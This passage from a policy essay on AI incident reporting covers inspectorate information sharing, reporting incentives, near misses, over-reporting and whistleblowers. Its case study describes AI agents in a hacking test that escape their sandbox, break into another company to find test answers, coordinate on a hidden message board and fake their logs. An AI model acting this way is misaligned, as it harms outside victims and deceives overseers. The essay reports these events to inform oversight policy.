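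The forum's members have dealt with this by limiting what they share and how recipients may use it. In March 2025, six companies signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which recipients may use only for listed safety and security purposes. The forum reports that this sharing has led to concrete improvements at member firms. But in May 2026 it was still exploring how to include governments, so developers may be warning one another about dangers that no inspectorate knows about.

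Inspectorates could adopt a similar restriction by agreeing not to use voluntarily shared information as evidence for a fine, much as aviation protects some safety reports. However, a developer could then volunteer its worst failures to shield them from enforcement. To prevent this, an enforcer should still be able to penalise the same failure if it obtains the evidence independently, and information that a developer is legally required to report should not be protected.

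Finally, inspectorates that share information may begin to copy one another. They may relax when a colleague has found nothing, and they can also exaggerate a warning, even when everyone is honest. Suppose inspectorates A and B each have one independent piece of evidence from the opening example. A tells B about its evidence, and B correctly raises its estimate to 25%. B then tells A its new estimate. If A assumes that B reached this figure alone, A will combine it with its own evidence and arrive at 57%, which is too high because it counts A's evidence twice.

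### Recording judgements before comparing them

Inspectorates can avoid most of this by committing themselves to a view before they see anyone else's. For a developer or model on a shared list, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Each inspectorate examines its own evidence and records an estimate of the chance of failure, using the same starting figure as the others.
2. It lists the evidence behind the estimate, says where each piece came from, and notes which dangers it did not examine.
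3. It deposits this record, with the date, where it can no longer change it.
4. Once everyone has done so, the inspectorates exchange records and look for evidence with a common source, which they count once.
5. They discuss the remaining evidence, and each records a revised estimate and its reasons for any change.

In the example of A and B, the records would show two estimates of 7.5% based on separate pieces of evidence, so the combined estimate would be 25%. If both estimates rested on the same developer report, the combined estimate would stay at 7.5%.

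A common starting figure makes the estimates comparable. If one inspectorate starts at 2% and another at 10%, they can disagree even when their evidence is equally strong, and they may waste time arguing about the evidence. The inspectorates don't all have to believe the figure, because its purpose is to separate what each one discovered from what it assumed at the start.

The inspectorates shouldn't have to agree at the end. Pressure for a joint conclusion gives the most senior or confident participant too much influence, and a lone dissenter may be the only one who looked in the right place. Whoever decides on the release should see all the estimates, original and revised. An overseer can later use these records to check whose first estimates were most accurate and whether the discussions made them better or worse. Such checks could add to the fear of blame, so inspectorates may share more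 freely if the overseer uses the records to improve methods rather than to punish honest mistakes.

The procedure takes time, and some warnings are too urgent to delay. If an inspectorate learns that a model is attacking a hospital, it should immediately tell everyone who can help stop the attack. Its colleagues can still write down what they already know before reading the details, which takes a few minutes and preserves most of the procedure's benefit.

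## When do reporting duties produce too few reports?

Inspectorates can share a warning only after one of them has received it, and the first people to notice a failure usually work for the developer. A developer may not report a failure because the law doesn't clearly require it to, because reporting would harm it more than staying silent, or because it has avoided finding out that anything was wrong. The gap in the law became obvious in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems and Californian officials concluded that the state's new reporting law didn't cover the attack.

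### The Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face began with an internal test in July 2026 of how well several OpenAI models could hack. OpenAI's researchers had switched off the usual cyber filters but confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. The agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test, although no one had told them to attack another company. About 1,200 agents found a makeshift message board where they could swap information, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

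The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
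| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full account, including the signs from May |

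In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and said it was sharing early findings to help other companies defend themselves. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it.

So the public learned of the attack because the victim, and then the developer, chose to disclose it. The research groups METR and Redwood Research also published an investigation on 26 August. But Mission Local reported that the groups had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident. Their review started with the events of 26 June, a month after the first signs.

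### Did the law require a report?

California's act was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. Under their shared definition, a critical safety incident must fit at least one of four categories.

| Category | What else must be true | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury results | No known injury |
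| A catastrophic risk comes to pass | Harm results, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No known harm on this scale |
| A developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | Arguably a loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed |

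The fourth category requires deception, and Arnold and Llerena noted in July that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it easier to argue that they were deceptive. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the exception for evaluations to cover the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and their reading is closer to the text, because the exception covers tests designed to bring out deception and this one measured hacking skill.

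The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met it, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The breach arguably did meet it, because the acts' definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks by models acting without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But every condition must be met, so a developer's lawyer could find an honest reason not to report.

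California's Office of Emergency Services took the narrow view. On 10 August, before METR published its findings about the logs, one of the office's deputy directors, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

Lawmakers had narrowed the definition on purpose. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), late amendments meant to address opponents' concerns limited some categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The changes make the duty lighter but also remove much of its value, because officials would learn that an AI system had killed 50 people even without a report.

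California's first yearly incident figures are due by 1 January 2027, according to Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and they need not include the Hugging Face breach. If they showed no incidents, legislators could wrongly conclude that little had gone wrong in 2026.

Nobody knows how many cases of AI agents gaining unauthorised access have stayed secret. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's act, concluded that the state still needed to ensure that government receives enough information on serious incidents.

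### When silence is cheaper

A clearer definition would help, but a developer could still break the law by staying silent. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell added self-reporting to the standard theory of law enforcement. In the simplest version, a firm that cares only about money will report an offence if

C < p·F,

where C is the cost of owning up, p is the chance that the authorities would otherwise find out, and F is the penalty if they do.

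Suppose an authority catches 10% of offenders and fines each $1 million, so that an offender expects to pay $100,000 on average. If the authority charges $99,000 to those who come forward, they do better by reporting, yet the offence still costs them almost as much as before. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identified two advantages of setting penalties this way. The authority saves the effort of finding offenders who report, and those offenders exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one. The offer works only if the authority keeps catching 10% of those who stay silent.

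Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so with a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. If the developer's lawyers see only an even chance that the event counts as a critical safety incident, it falls to $50,000. Filling in the form costs much less than that, but a report can lead to an investigation. The Illinois act also penalises large developers that fail to follow their own safety plans, with the same maximum, so an honest report may give the state evidence of another violation. The act doesn't guarantee a lower penalty for developers that report their own violations. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause names only large developers, so F appears to be zero for the smaller ones.

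For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a $1 million fine matters much less than its reputation. Let R be the reputational loss if the company reports the incident, and H the loss if someone else exposes it. The company now reports if

C + R < p·(F + H).

Suppose R is $20 million and H is $60 million, with H higher because customers punish a cover-up more than a mistake. If we leave out C and the chance of exposure is 10%, silence costs $6.1 million on average, compared with $20 million for reporting. The table shows how likely exposure must be before reporting costs less.

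| Maximum fine | Reputational loss from reporting | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20 million | 33% |
| $3 million | $20 million | 32% |
| $10 million | $20 million | 29% |
| $1 million | $2 million, because the report stays confidential | 3% |

Restoring the $10 million penalty that California's lawmakers dropped would barely change a developer's decision about whether to report. At a 10% chance of exposure, the fine alone would have to exceed $140 million to make reporting cheaper than staying silent. Confidentiality affects the decision far more in this example. Illinois and California exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, but officials may pass them on, so a developer can't be sure that its report will stay with the office that receives it. Secrecy also harms other companies, because a company that doesn't know about an attack can't check its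 own systems for the same weakness.

Governments can also make exposure more likely, for example by rewarding whistleblowers or listening to victims. Illinois will let any member of the public report a critical safety incident. Officials must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. A victim may also know only part of what happened, as Hugging Face did on 16 July.

OpenAI's quick disclosure fits the theory. By 20 July the victim had already gone public and was studying the evidence, so the chance of exposure was probably far above 10%. We can therefore learn little from the case about what developers do when no outsider has noticed anything. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then announced an investigation, and members of Congress demanded records, which could make others less willing to come forward. Both responses were reasonable after an attack on another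 company, but as Arnold and Llerena point out, the companies that say most under a voluntary system also attract the most scrutiny.

### The incentive not to look

A developer can avoid having to either report a problem or hide it by never finding it. American environmental regulators faced this difficulty in the 1990s. In 1993, Colorado fined the brewer Coors more than $1 million over air pollution that the company had found in its own study and reported. Other firms could conclude that it was safer not to measure their own pollution.

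A firm needs a reason to test whether it complies with the law, and a reason to comply. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) treats these as connected problems, because a remedy for one can make the other worse. If the government punishes every violation the firm finds, the firm will test less, but it has less reason to avoid violations if the government forgives them all.

An invented example shows how this might work in AI. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can escape its sandbox. A test that is certain to reveal the flaw, if it exists, would cost $100,000. If the test found the flaw, the developer would have to report it and would lose $5 million from delays and lost business. If the developer doesn't test, there is a 10% chance that an existing flaw will cause an escape, which would cost the developer $30 million and other people $100 million.

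Testing costs the developer $1.1 million on average: $100,000 for the test, plus a 20% chance of losing $5 million. Not testing costs it an average of only $600,000, because the chance that the flaw exists and causes an escape is 2%. So the developer saves an average of $500,000 by not testing, while other people bear an expected loss of $2 million.

A higher fine for hiding known flaws would not help, because a developer that hasn't looked has no known flaw to hide. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making fines depend on how hard the firm investigated. In the example, if the developer faced an extra fine of more than $25 million for an escape it had made no effort to foresee, it would test. If reporting a flaw cost less than $2.5 million, it would also test, but it would have less reason to build the model carefully. The extra fine needed is many times larger than any fine in the state acts.

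The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a milder version. As Pfaff and Sanchirico recount in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), several states had made companies' internal audits confidential, so they couldn't be used as evidence in court, and some proposed immunity for firms that reported and corrected their violations. The EPA responded with its own policy in 1995, revised in 2000, which waived the punitive part of a fine for firms that found a violation through regular audits, disclosed it promptly and corrected it. The agency could still recover any money these firms had saved by breaking the rules.

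Firms did report their own violations, but Pfaff and Sanchirico found that these were minor compared with those the agency's inspections uncovered. The firms may have had no serious violations, or they may have reported only the minor ones, but in either case the agency still needed its inspectors.

The state AI laws can also reward ignorance. The Illinois deadline depends on a developer's "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and a developer that never follows up an odd alert might never form that belief. OpenAI's staff may have had purely technical reasons for letting the test continue on 27 June, but the law gave them no extra reason to investigate further.

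### Testing duties and regular reports

The state laws partly address this problem by requiring large developers to describe in their safety plans how they assess catastrophic risk, including risk from models that only their own staff use, and to follow those plans. But each developer writes its own plan and can set undemanding requirements, and a developer that has not assessed its internal use has nothing to put in its regular summaries to the state. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of duty encourages companies to skip assessments or do them badly unless the law sets a minimum standard.

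A useful minimum standard for testing would list the dangers to test for, require the tests before staff start using a model widely, and specify how much effort a test needs. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning on their tasks, so a developer that gave its agents only a few minutes in testing could easily have missed the behaviour. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a test took place, but needs expertise to judge whether the testers made a serious effort.

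Regular reports reduce the stigma of reporting. If every developer files one every three months, whether or not anything has gone wrong, filing no longer suggests that the company is in trouble. Arnold and Llerena add that developers could combine and anonymise some of the information. They also cite METR and other evaluators, who argue that reporting at fixed intervals saves time and removes the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release.

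Regular reports also make a company state whether an escape has occurred instead of staying silent. Illinois forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that hides an escape by declaring that none has occurred breaks this rule as well as the duty to report. The act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that hadn't looked for escapes might try to use this excuse, so the form should require it to state what it checked, how, and what it left out.

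However, quarterly reports are too slow for some dangers. If OpenAI had prepared a summary for April to June, officials might not have received it until after the attack in July. California keeps these summaries confidential, so the public can't tell whether any mentioned the message board. Arnold and Llerena would combine the regular reports with a brief early notice, followed by details once the developer has dealt with the incident.

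### Reporting to a body that cannot punish

Aviation has done the most to make it safe to admit mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

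The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead, in what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's staff can contact the reporter for details, then remove the name and other identifying information before adding the account to a database. The reporter receives a dated receipt. If the FAA learns of the event from another source, a pilot who reported an unintentional violation within ten days can normally use the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

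*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares this aviation system with ten others. In one of these, drug manufacturers must report harmful side effects to the Food and Drug Administration, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Of the 11 systems, only the aviation one both protected people who reported from the regulator's penalties and published reports only in anonymised form. The researchers also caution that voluntary systems can receive too few reports even when they protect people who report.

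Legal protection removes only one of the reasons people don't report incidents. In American health care, a 2005 federal law made voluntary patient-safety reports confidential and protected staff from retaliation. Recent studies still found that between one in eight and one in three hospital patients suffered harm connected with their care, according to California Correctional Health Care Services' *Patient Safety Program Report*. This doesn't prove that the law failed, since harm might have been more common without it. But ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, lists other reasons for not reporting, including lack of time, unclear procedures and the belief that harmless incidents aren't worth reporting. Some clinicians hear nothing after they report and conclude that it makes no difference. An AI inspectorate that wants engineers to keep reporting should therefore tell them what it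 did with their earlier reports.

Getting this kind of candour means giving up some accountability. The FAA can't base a penalty on a pilot's confession, and the public can't see which airline was involved. This trade-off may be worthwhile when many companies share the same weakness, because they can all correct it. It is less worthwhile when one company is careless, because its competitors have little to learn and its customers don't know to avoid it.

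Anonymity would also be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Anyone in the industry could probably guess which company had written an anonymous report about a swarm of agents escaping from a hacking test. Developers would have to rely more on a promise that officials won't use the report against them.

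Aviation's exception for accidents suggests that that promise should not cover incidents that harm outsiders. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May had not harmed any outsider, as far as is known, so protecting a report about it would have had little downside for the public. But the attack on Hugging Face had a victim, who deserved an account of who was responsible.

### Should developers have to report near misses?

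Proposals for AI reporting differ on whether the law should require developers to report near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, wants near misses kept out of compulsory reporting. It argues that broad definitions would bury serious incidents under trivial ones and make companies more guarded with one another. But Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers report near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts. Several of the researchers had worked at Google DeepMind, a member of the forum, so opinion within the industry isn't uniform.

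Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm. It treats the rest of the design as a set of choices, including the system's purpose, who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters can stay anonymous. The right answers to the other choices depend on the purpose, since a research body looking for patterns can do without the names and penalties that a regulator looking for violations needs.

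| Proposal | Compulsory reports | Near misses | How to encourage candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gailmard and colleagues | At first, only narrowly defined, severe events | Part of what reporting systems should capture; less severe events go through a voluntary channel | Protection from liability |
| Frontier Model Forum | Precisely defined incidents with concrete thresholds | Voluntary sharing | Sharing never triggers a duty to report |
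| Kolt and colleagues | Leave open how far the law should compel reports | Report to governments, developers and experts | Only developers that contribute information receive it |
| Wei and Heim | Depends on the system's purpose | Count as incidents | Anonymity is one of the design choices |
| Arnold and Llerena | Brief reports on a wide range of events, some before any harm | Include those that reveal new dangers or failed safeguards | Confidentiality, with some reports combined and anonymised |

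Reports of actual harm arrive too rarely to show whether the risk is growing. Suppose agents escape from their sandboxes 20 times a year across the industry, and each escape has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. An authority that hears only about serious harm has a 67% chance of hearing nothing all year. If escapes doubled to 40, it would still have a 45% chance of hearing nothing. An authority that received a report of every escape would see the increase at once.

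Voluntary reports can't replace this count. If an authority received 10 voluntary reports one year and 20 the next, escapes might have doubled, or developers might have become more open. The authority can measure a trend only if developers must report every event of a certain kind.

The forum's worry about trivial reports is still reasonable, and too broad a duty can also do damage. That is a reason to choose the reportable events carefully, and OpenAI has suggested one way to do so. In August it asked California to extend the act to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal covers conduct that could get past another company's security controls and expose that company's confidential information. It would clearly have covered the Hugging Face breach, whether or not anyone was hurt, but probably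 not the message board in May, which the agents had built inside OpenAI's own systems.

A better rule would also require a short notice whenever a model gains network access that its developer meant to deny it. Developers can usually check this in their logs, without judging whether the model intended to deceive anyone. If the rule had used California's 15-day deadline, the state would have heard about OpenAI's agents by the middle of June. Officials might not have understood the danger, since OpenAI's own staff let the test continue after a later alert. But if officials had passed the warning on, other developers could have checked their sandboxes a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

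## When do reporting duties produce too many reports?

A duty to report every near miss would tell inspectorates more about what goes wrong, but it could also bring in more reports than they can examine. Bank reporting has had this problem for decades. Governments require banks to report customers who may be laundering money (disguising the origin of criminal proceeds) and fine banks that fail to report a launderer. Banks respond by reporting many innocent people, who once included Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

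### How a higher fine can make reports less useful

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built the first formal model of this problem. It has one bank and one government agency, which act in turn:

1. A customer makes a transfer, which may or may not be laundering.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for a check. A check shows either a warning sign or no sign. The sign is more common in laundering but never conclusive.
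3. The bank decides whether to report the transfer. A report takes staff time and is too short to convey everything the bank knows.
4. The agency sees only whether the bank sent a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the agency proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. Nobody penalises the bank for reporting an honest customer.

A bank that has checked a transfer will report it if

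p·d·F > c,

where p is the chance of laundering given what the bank saw, d is the chance that the agency would uncover laundering without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of a report. The bank therefore reports any transfer for which p is above c/(d·F). If the fine rises tenfold, the bank starts to report transfers that are only a tenth as suspicious.

Suppose 5% of transfers are laundering, and the warning sign appears in 90% of those and 10% of honest ones. The chance of laundering is then 32% with the sign and 0.6% without it. A check costs the bank $20 and a report costs $100. As long as the bank reports only transfers with the sign, the agency investigates 55% of the reported transfers and 1% of the rest. The table applies Takáts's formulas to these invented figures.

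| Fine for silence | What the bank does | Laundering the agency uncovers |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $8,800 | Checks nothing and reports nothing | 9% |
| $76,000 to $1.72 million | Checks everything and reports transfers with the sign | 50% |
| Above $1.72 million | Checks everything and reports everything | 9% |

Between $8,800 and $76,000, the bank and the agency never settle into a fixed pattern. When the bank stops checking, the agency investigates more unreported transfers, which makes checking worthwhile again.

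The agency investigates about 9% of all transfers in every row, but it catches far more launderers in the middle row because it can use the reports to choose which transfers to investigate. In the model, a very high fine is worse than no fine because it leads the bank to report every transfer. The agency then knows no more than it would with no reports, and the bank has wasted money on checking and filing.

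Takáts also found that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The agency investigates more when the harm is greater, so a bank that fails to report laundering is already more likely to be caught. Raising the fine as well could push the bank into reporting everything.

The obvious remedy is a lower fine. Takáts also suggests charging banks for each report and creating a safe harbour, a period in which supervisors promise not to fine banks that report well. The charge makes the bank pay part of the cost that a weak report imposes on the agency. In the example, a charge of $300 would raise the highest safe fine from $1.72 million to $6.9 million. The government could return the charges to the banking industry as a whole without weakening each bank's incentive to avoid filing weak reports.

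A charge is essential when reports are very cheap. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $2, no fine would work by itself in the example, because any fine large enough to make the bank check its transfers would also make it report all of them. AI systems that draft reports could have this effect.

Frontier developers are currently more likely to file too few reports than too many, because a report can cost them millions of dollars in lost reputation and the state acts' fines are small by comparison. But many proposals to encourage candor would make reporting confidential, routine and cheap. If they succeed, the risk of too many reports will grow, especially if legislators also raise the fines.

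The model also assumes that a report contains little beyond "this looks suspicious". This is roughly true of the short statements American states require, but the EU's form also covers the chain of events and the root cause. An inspectorate could go further and ask developers to estimate how likely each event is to be serious. Developers might exaggerate to protect themselves, so the inspectorate would need to compare their estimates with what it found in its investigations.

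### How far triage can repair a flood

Suppose developers notice 10,000 odd events in a year, of which 100 are serious, and an inspectorate can investigate 200 reports. If the developers report carefully, they send 80 serious events and 99 harmless ones. The inspectorate investigates all 179 and finds the 80 serious ones.

Suppose fear of a fine makes the developers report 98 serious events and 2,970 harmless ones. Only 3% of the reports are now serious, compared with 45% before. If the inspectorate investigates 200 of the 3,068 reports at random, it finds about six serious events. It would need about 2,500 investigations to find 80.

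However, the frightened developers held back only two serious events, while the careful ones held back 20. The inspectorate could benefit from the extra reports if it had a good method of triage, meaning a quick review to decide which reports to investigate. The table shows how many serious events it would find. The last column is for an inspectorate whose staff spend half an hour triaging each report and 20 hours on each investigation, which leaves time for only 123 investigations.

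| Serious reports kept | Harmless reports kept | Reports left | Serious events found if triage takes no time | Found if triage takes staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No triage | No triage | 3,068 | 6 | 6 |
| 70% | 20% | 663 | 21 | 13 |
| 80% | 10% | 375 | 42 | 26 |
| 90% | 5% | 237 | 75 | 46 |
| 95% | 2% | 153 | 93 | 75 |

Even mediocre triage is much better than choosing at random. But once staff time is counted, the best triage in the table still finds fewer serious events than careful reporting did. An official with a half-page statement would find it hard to judge an event as well as an engineer who has the logs.

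Triage works best when the inspectorate has information that the developer lacks. The inspectorate could compare a report with complaints from victims, its own test results or another developer's account of the same flaw. It also needs to test its triage. Serious events would make up only about 0.3% of the reports discarded in the fourth row, so a random check of 100 discards would probably find none. The inspectorate would learn more by planting a few realistic reports of serious events and seeing whether staff kept them.

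### What happened when banks reported more

American figures from the early 2000s fit the theory. Takáts reports that total fines imposed by FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, for failing to report suspicious activity rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports whether or not they found a transaction suspicious. But the attacks of September 2001 changed many things at once, and prosecutors may have turned to other crimes for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reports.

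Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, compared the United States with the Netherlands. Both countries began with fixed rules, such as requiring banks to report all cash transactions above a certain amount, and later asked banks to use their own judgement as well. Reports by American banks rose from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007. Dutch reports fell from about 51,000 in 2005 to 25,000 in 2007, while convictions rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. The Dutch convicted about 15 people per million inhabitants a year, compared with about three in American federal courts.

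Unger and van Waarden attribute much of the difference to penalties. American authorities had fined single banks between $24 million and $80 million, while the Dutch maximum was €150,000 and most Dutch fines were far smaller. They see these penalties as part of a wider legal culture in which American companies expect lawsuits and harsh punishment, so they protect themselves by reporting too much. Dutch officials preferred to advise and educate, and had worked out the new reporting criteria with the banks. If this account is right, a government that copies the low Dutch fines may still get too many reports, because companies used to harsh enforcement may go on reporting defensively.

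The Dutch also sorted reports better. Their financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, could link them to police files, tax records and bank accounts. It judged 48% of the banks' reports in 2007 to be suspicious. Linking so much data reduced people's privacy.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because its Dutch totals leave out money-transfer businesses. These sent 88% of all Dutch reports in 2007, when total reports rose from about 173,000 to 214,000. Unger and van Waarden attribute much of the increase to two large firms that had recently become subject to the reporting duty. The Dutch had also raised the threshold for automatic reports by banks in 2005, so some of the decline came from this rule change rather than from better judgement.

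Reports have since surged in the Netherlands too. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) records more than 3 million reports in 2025. The unit declared about 92,000 transactions suspicious, equivalent to roughly 3% of the reports, compared with 21% in 2007. Fines explain only part of such changes. Credit card companies sent about 11,000 reports in 2023 and more than 420,000 in 2024, after the Dutch central bank (DNB) told them to report all forms of fraud, including old cases. DNB has also noted that banks' reports rose sharply and that its own legal powers had expanded over the years. In Germany, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026), reports reached a record number in 2025, while the financial intelligence unit passed on significantly fewer analyses.

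Fixed thresholds produced 60% of the Dutch reports in 2025 but only 12% to 19% of the transactions that the unit judged suspicious, depending on the type of case. These reports usually contain little context, although analysts find them useful for filling gaps in open cases. If AI developers had to send a notice whenever a model gained forbidden network access, an AI inspectorate could store the notices in a searchable database, count them and look for patterns. Its staff could then spend their reading time on reports that developers sent because someone was worried.

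The most careful test of the theory, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), studied 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, 325 of which were inspected. It compared each inspected bank's reports in the quarters before and after the inspection with those of uninspected banks, giving more weight to banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region and past reporting.

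After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports. The Italian financial intelligence unit rates the risk of each report, and the share rated high-risk did not change significantly, so there was no sign of the fall in quality that Takáts had feared. Almost all of the increase came from banks that faced disciplinary action after the inspection, which could be as mild as a letter of reprimand.

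The banks also rated the risk of their own reports. The share they rated high-risk rose by about seven percentage points, but the share the unit rated high-risk did not clearly rise. The banks may have come to take suspicious transfers more seriously, or they may have wanted to look diligent. An AI inspectorate that asks developers to grade their own incidents could get unreliable ratings for the same reasons.

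Inspectors did not choose the banks at random, so a hidden difference between the groups could explain part of the result. An extended version of the study, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), added data on what investigators did with the reports. Some of the extra reports proved relevant to investigations. There was also some evidence that inspections made banks better at recognising suspicious transfers.

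Another Italian study, *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), reached the gloomier conclusion that banks had probably become too ready to report, which deterred launderers but produced more false alarms. It used provincial data for 2009 to 2012, just after Italy had asked banks to rely more on their own judgement. Its estimate of how readily banks reported came from the number of reports relative to local crime. Gara and colleagues had a rating for each report, so their evidence on quality is stronger.

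The Italian inspections are consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that moderate pressure improves reporting. A letter of reprimand to a lax bank is much milder than a $50 million fine. The studies suggest that inspectorates can press for more reports without losing quality if they keep penalties moderate and check the reports they receive. The studies don't show at what point a fine becomes too high, and nobody has measured that point for AI developers.

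### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

A government can also reward people for reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, private citizens who sue companies for defrauding the federal government can keep a share of the money recovered.

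Rewards have an advantage over fines for silence, because the whistleblower is paid only if the claim holds up. Suppose an employee would receive $300,000 for a confirmed report, but reporting would do $150,000 of damage to their career. An employee who cared only about money would report if the claim had more than a 50% chance of being confirmed. If a law against retaliation cut the damage to $15,000, any chance above 5% would be enough. Protection can therefore bring in weak claims as well as strong ones, particularly when combined with a large reward.

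The economists Paolo Buccirossi, Giovanni Immordino and Giancarlo Spagnolo modelled the danger of deliberately false reports. They concluded that larger rewards require tougher penalties for fraudulent reports and courts that can tell true claims from false ones. In a country with weak courts, a reward scheme could do more harm than good.

Evidence from the United States on rewarding whistleblowers is fairly encouraging. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where rewards are often available because the government is a major customer, but only 14% in industries without such rewards. The industries also differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. In a later study, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that where courts were friendlier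 to people claiming rewards, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits and a larger share of the lawsuits settled. That share should have fallen if rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims.

A few people can overwhelm a reporting channel. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An inspectorate can handle this by grouping tips by sender, which is much easier than judging each tip on its merits.

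California's AI law protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. An engineer on another team who noticed agents using a secret message board might have to rely on general employment law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The Illinois act contains similar protections and requirements for internal channels, according to the law firm Cooley. In the EU, the general law on whistleblowers now covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, and requires member states to penalise those who lied.

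A reward scheme modelled on the SEC's would offer whistleblowers little under the state acts. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so a whistleblower could expect at most $300,000, which is less than a senior AI engineer can earn in a year. Paying a fixed sum from public funds would avoid this problem, but legislators would have to decide how much to pay for a warning when no harm has yet occurred. For now, stronger protection for a wider group of staff looks like the better option. Few reports from insiders to AI inspectorates are publicly known, so the benefit of hearing weak claims outweighs the risk of receiving too many.

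### When one event becomes many reports

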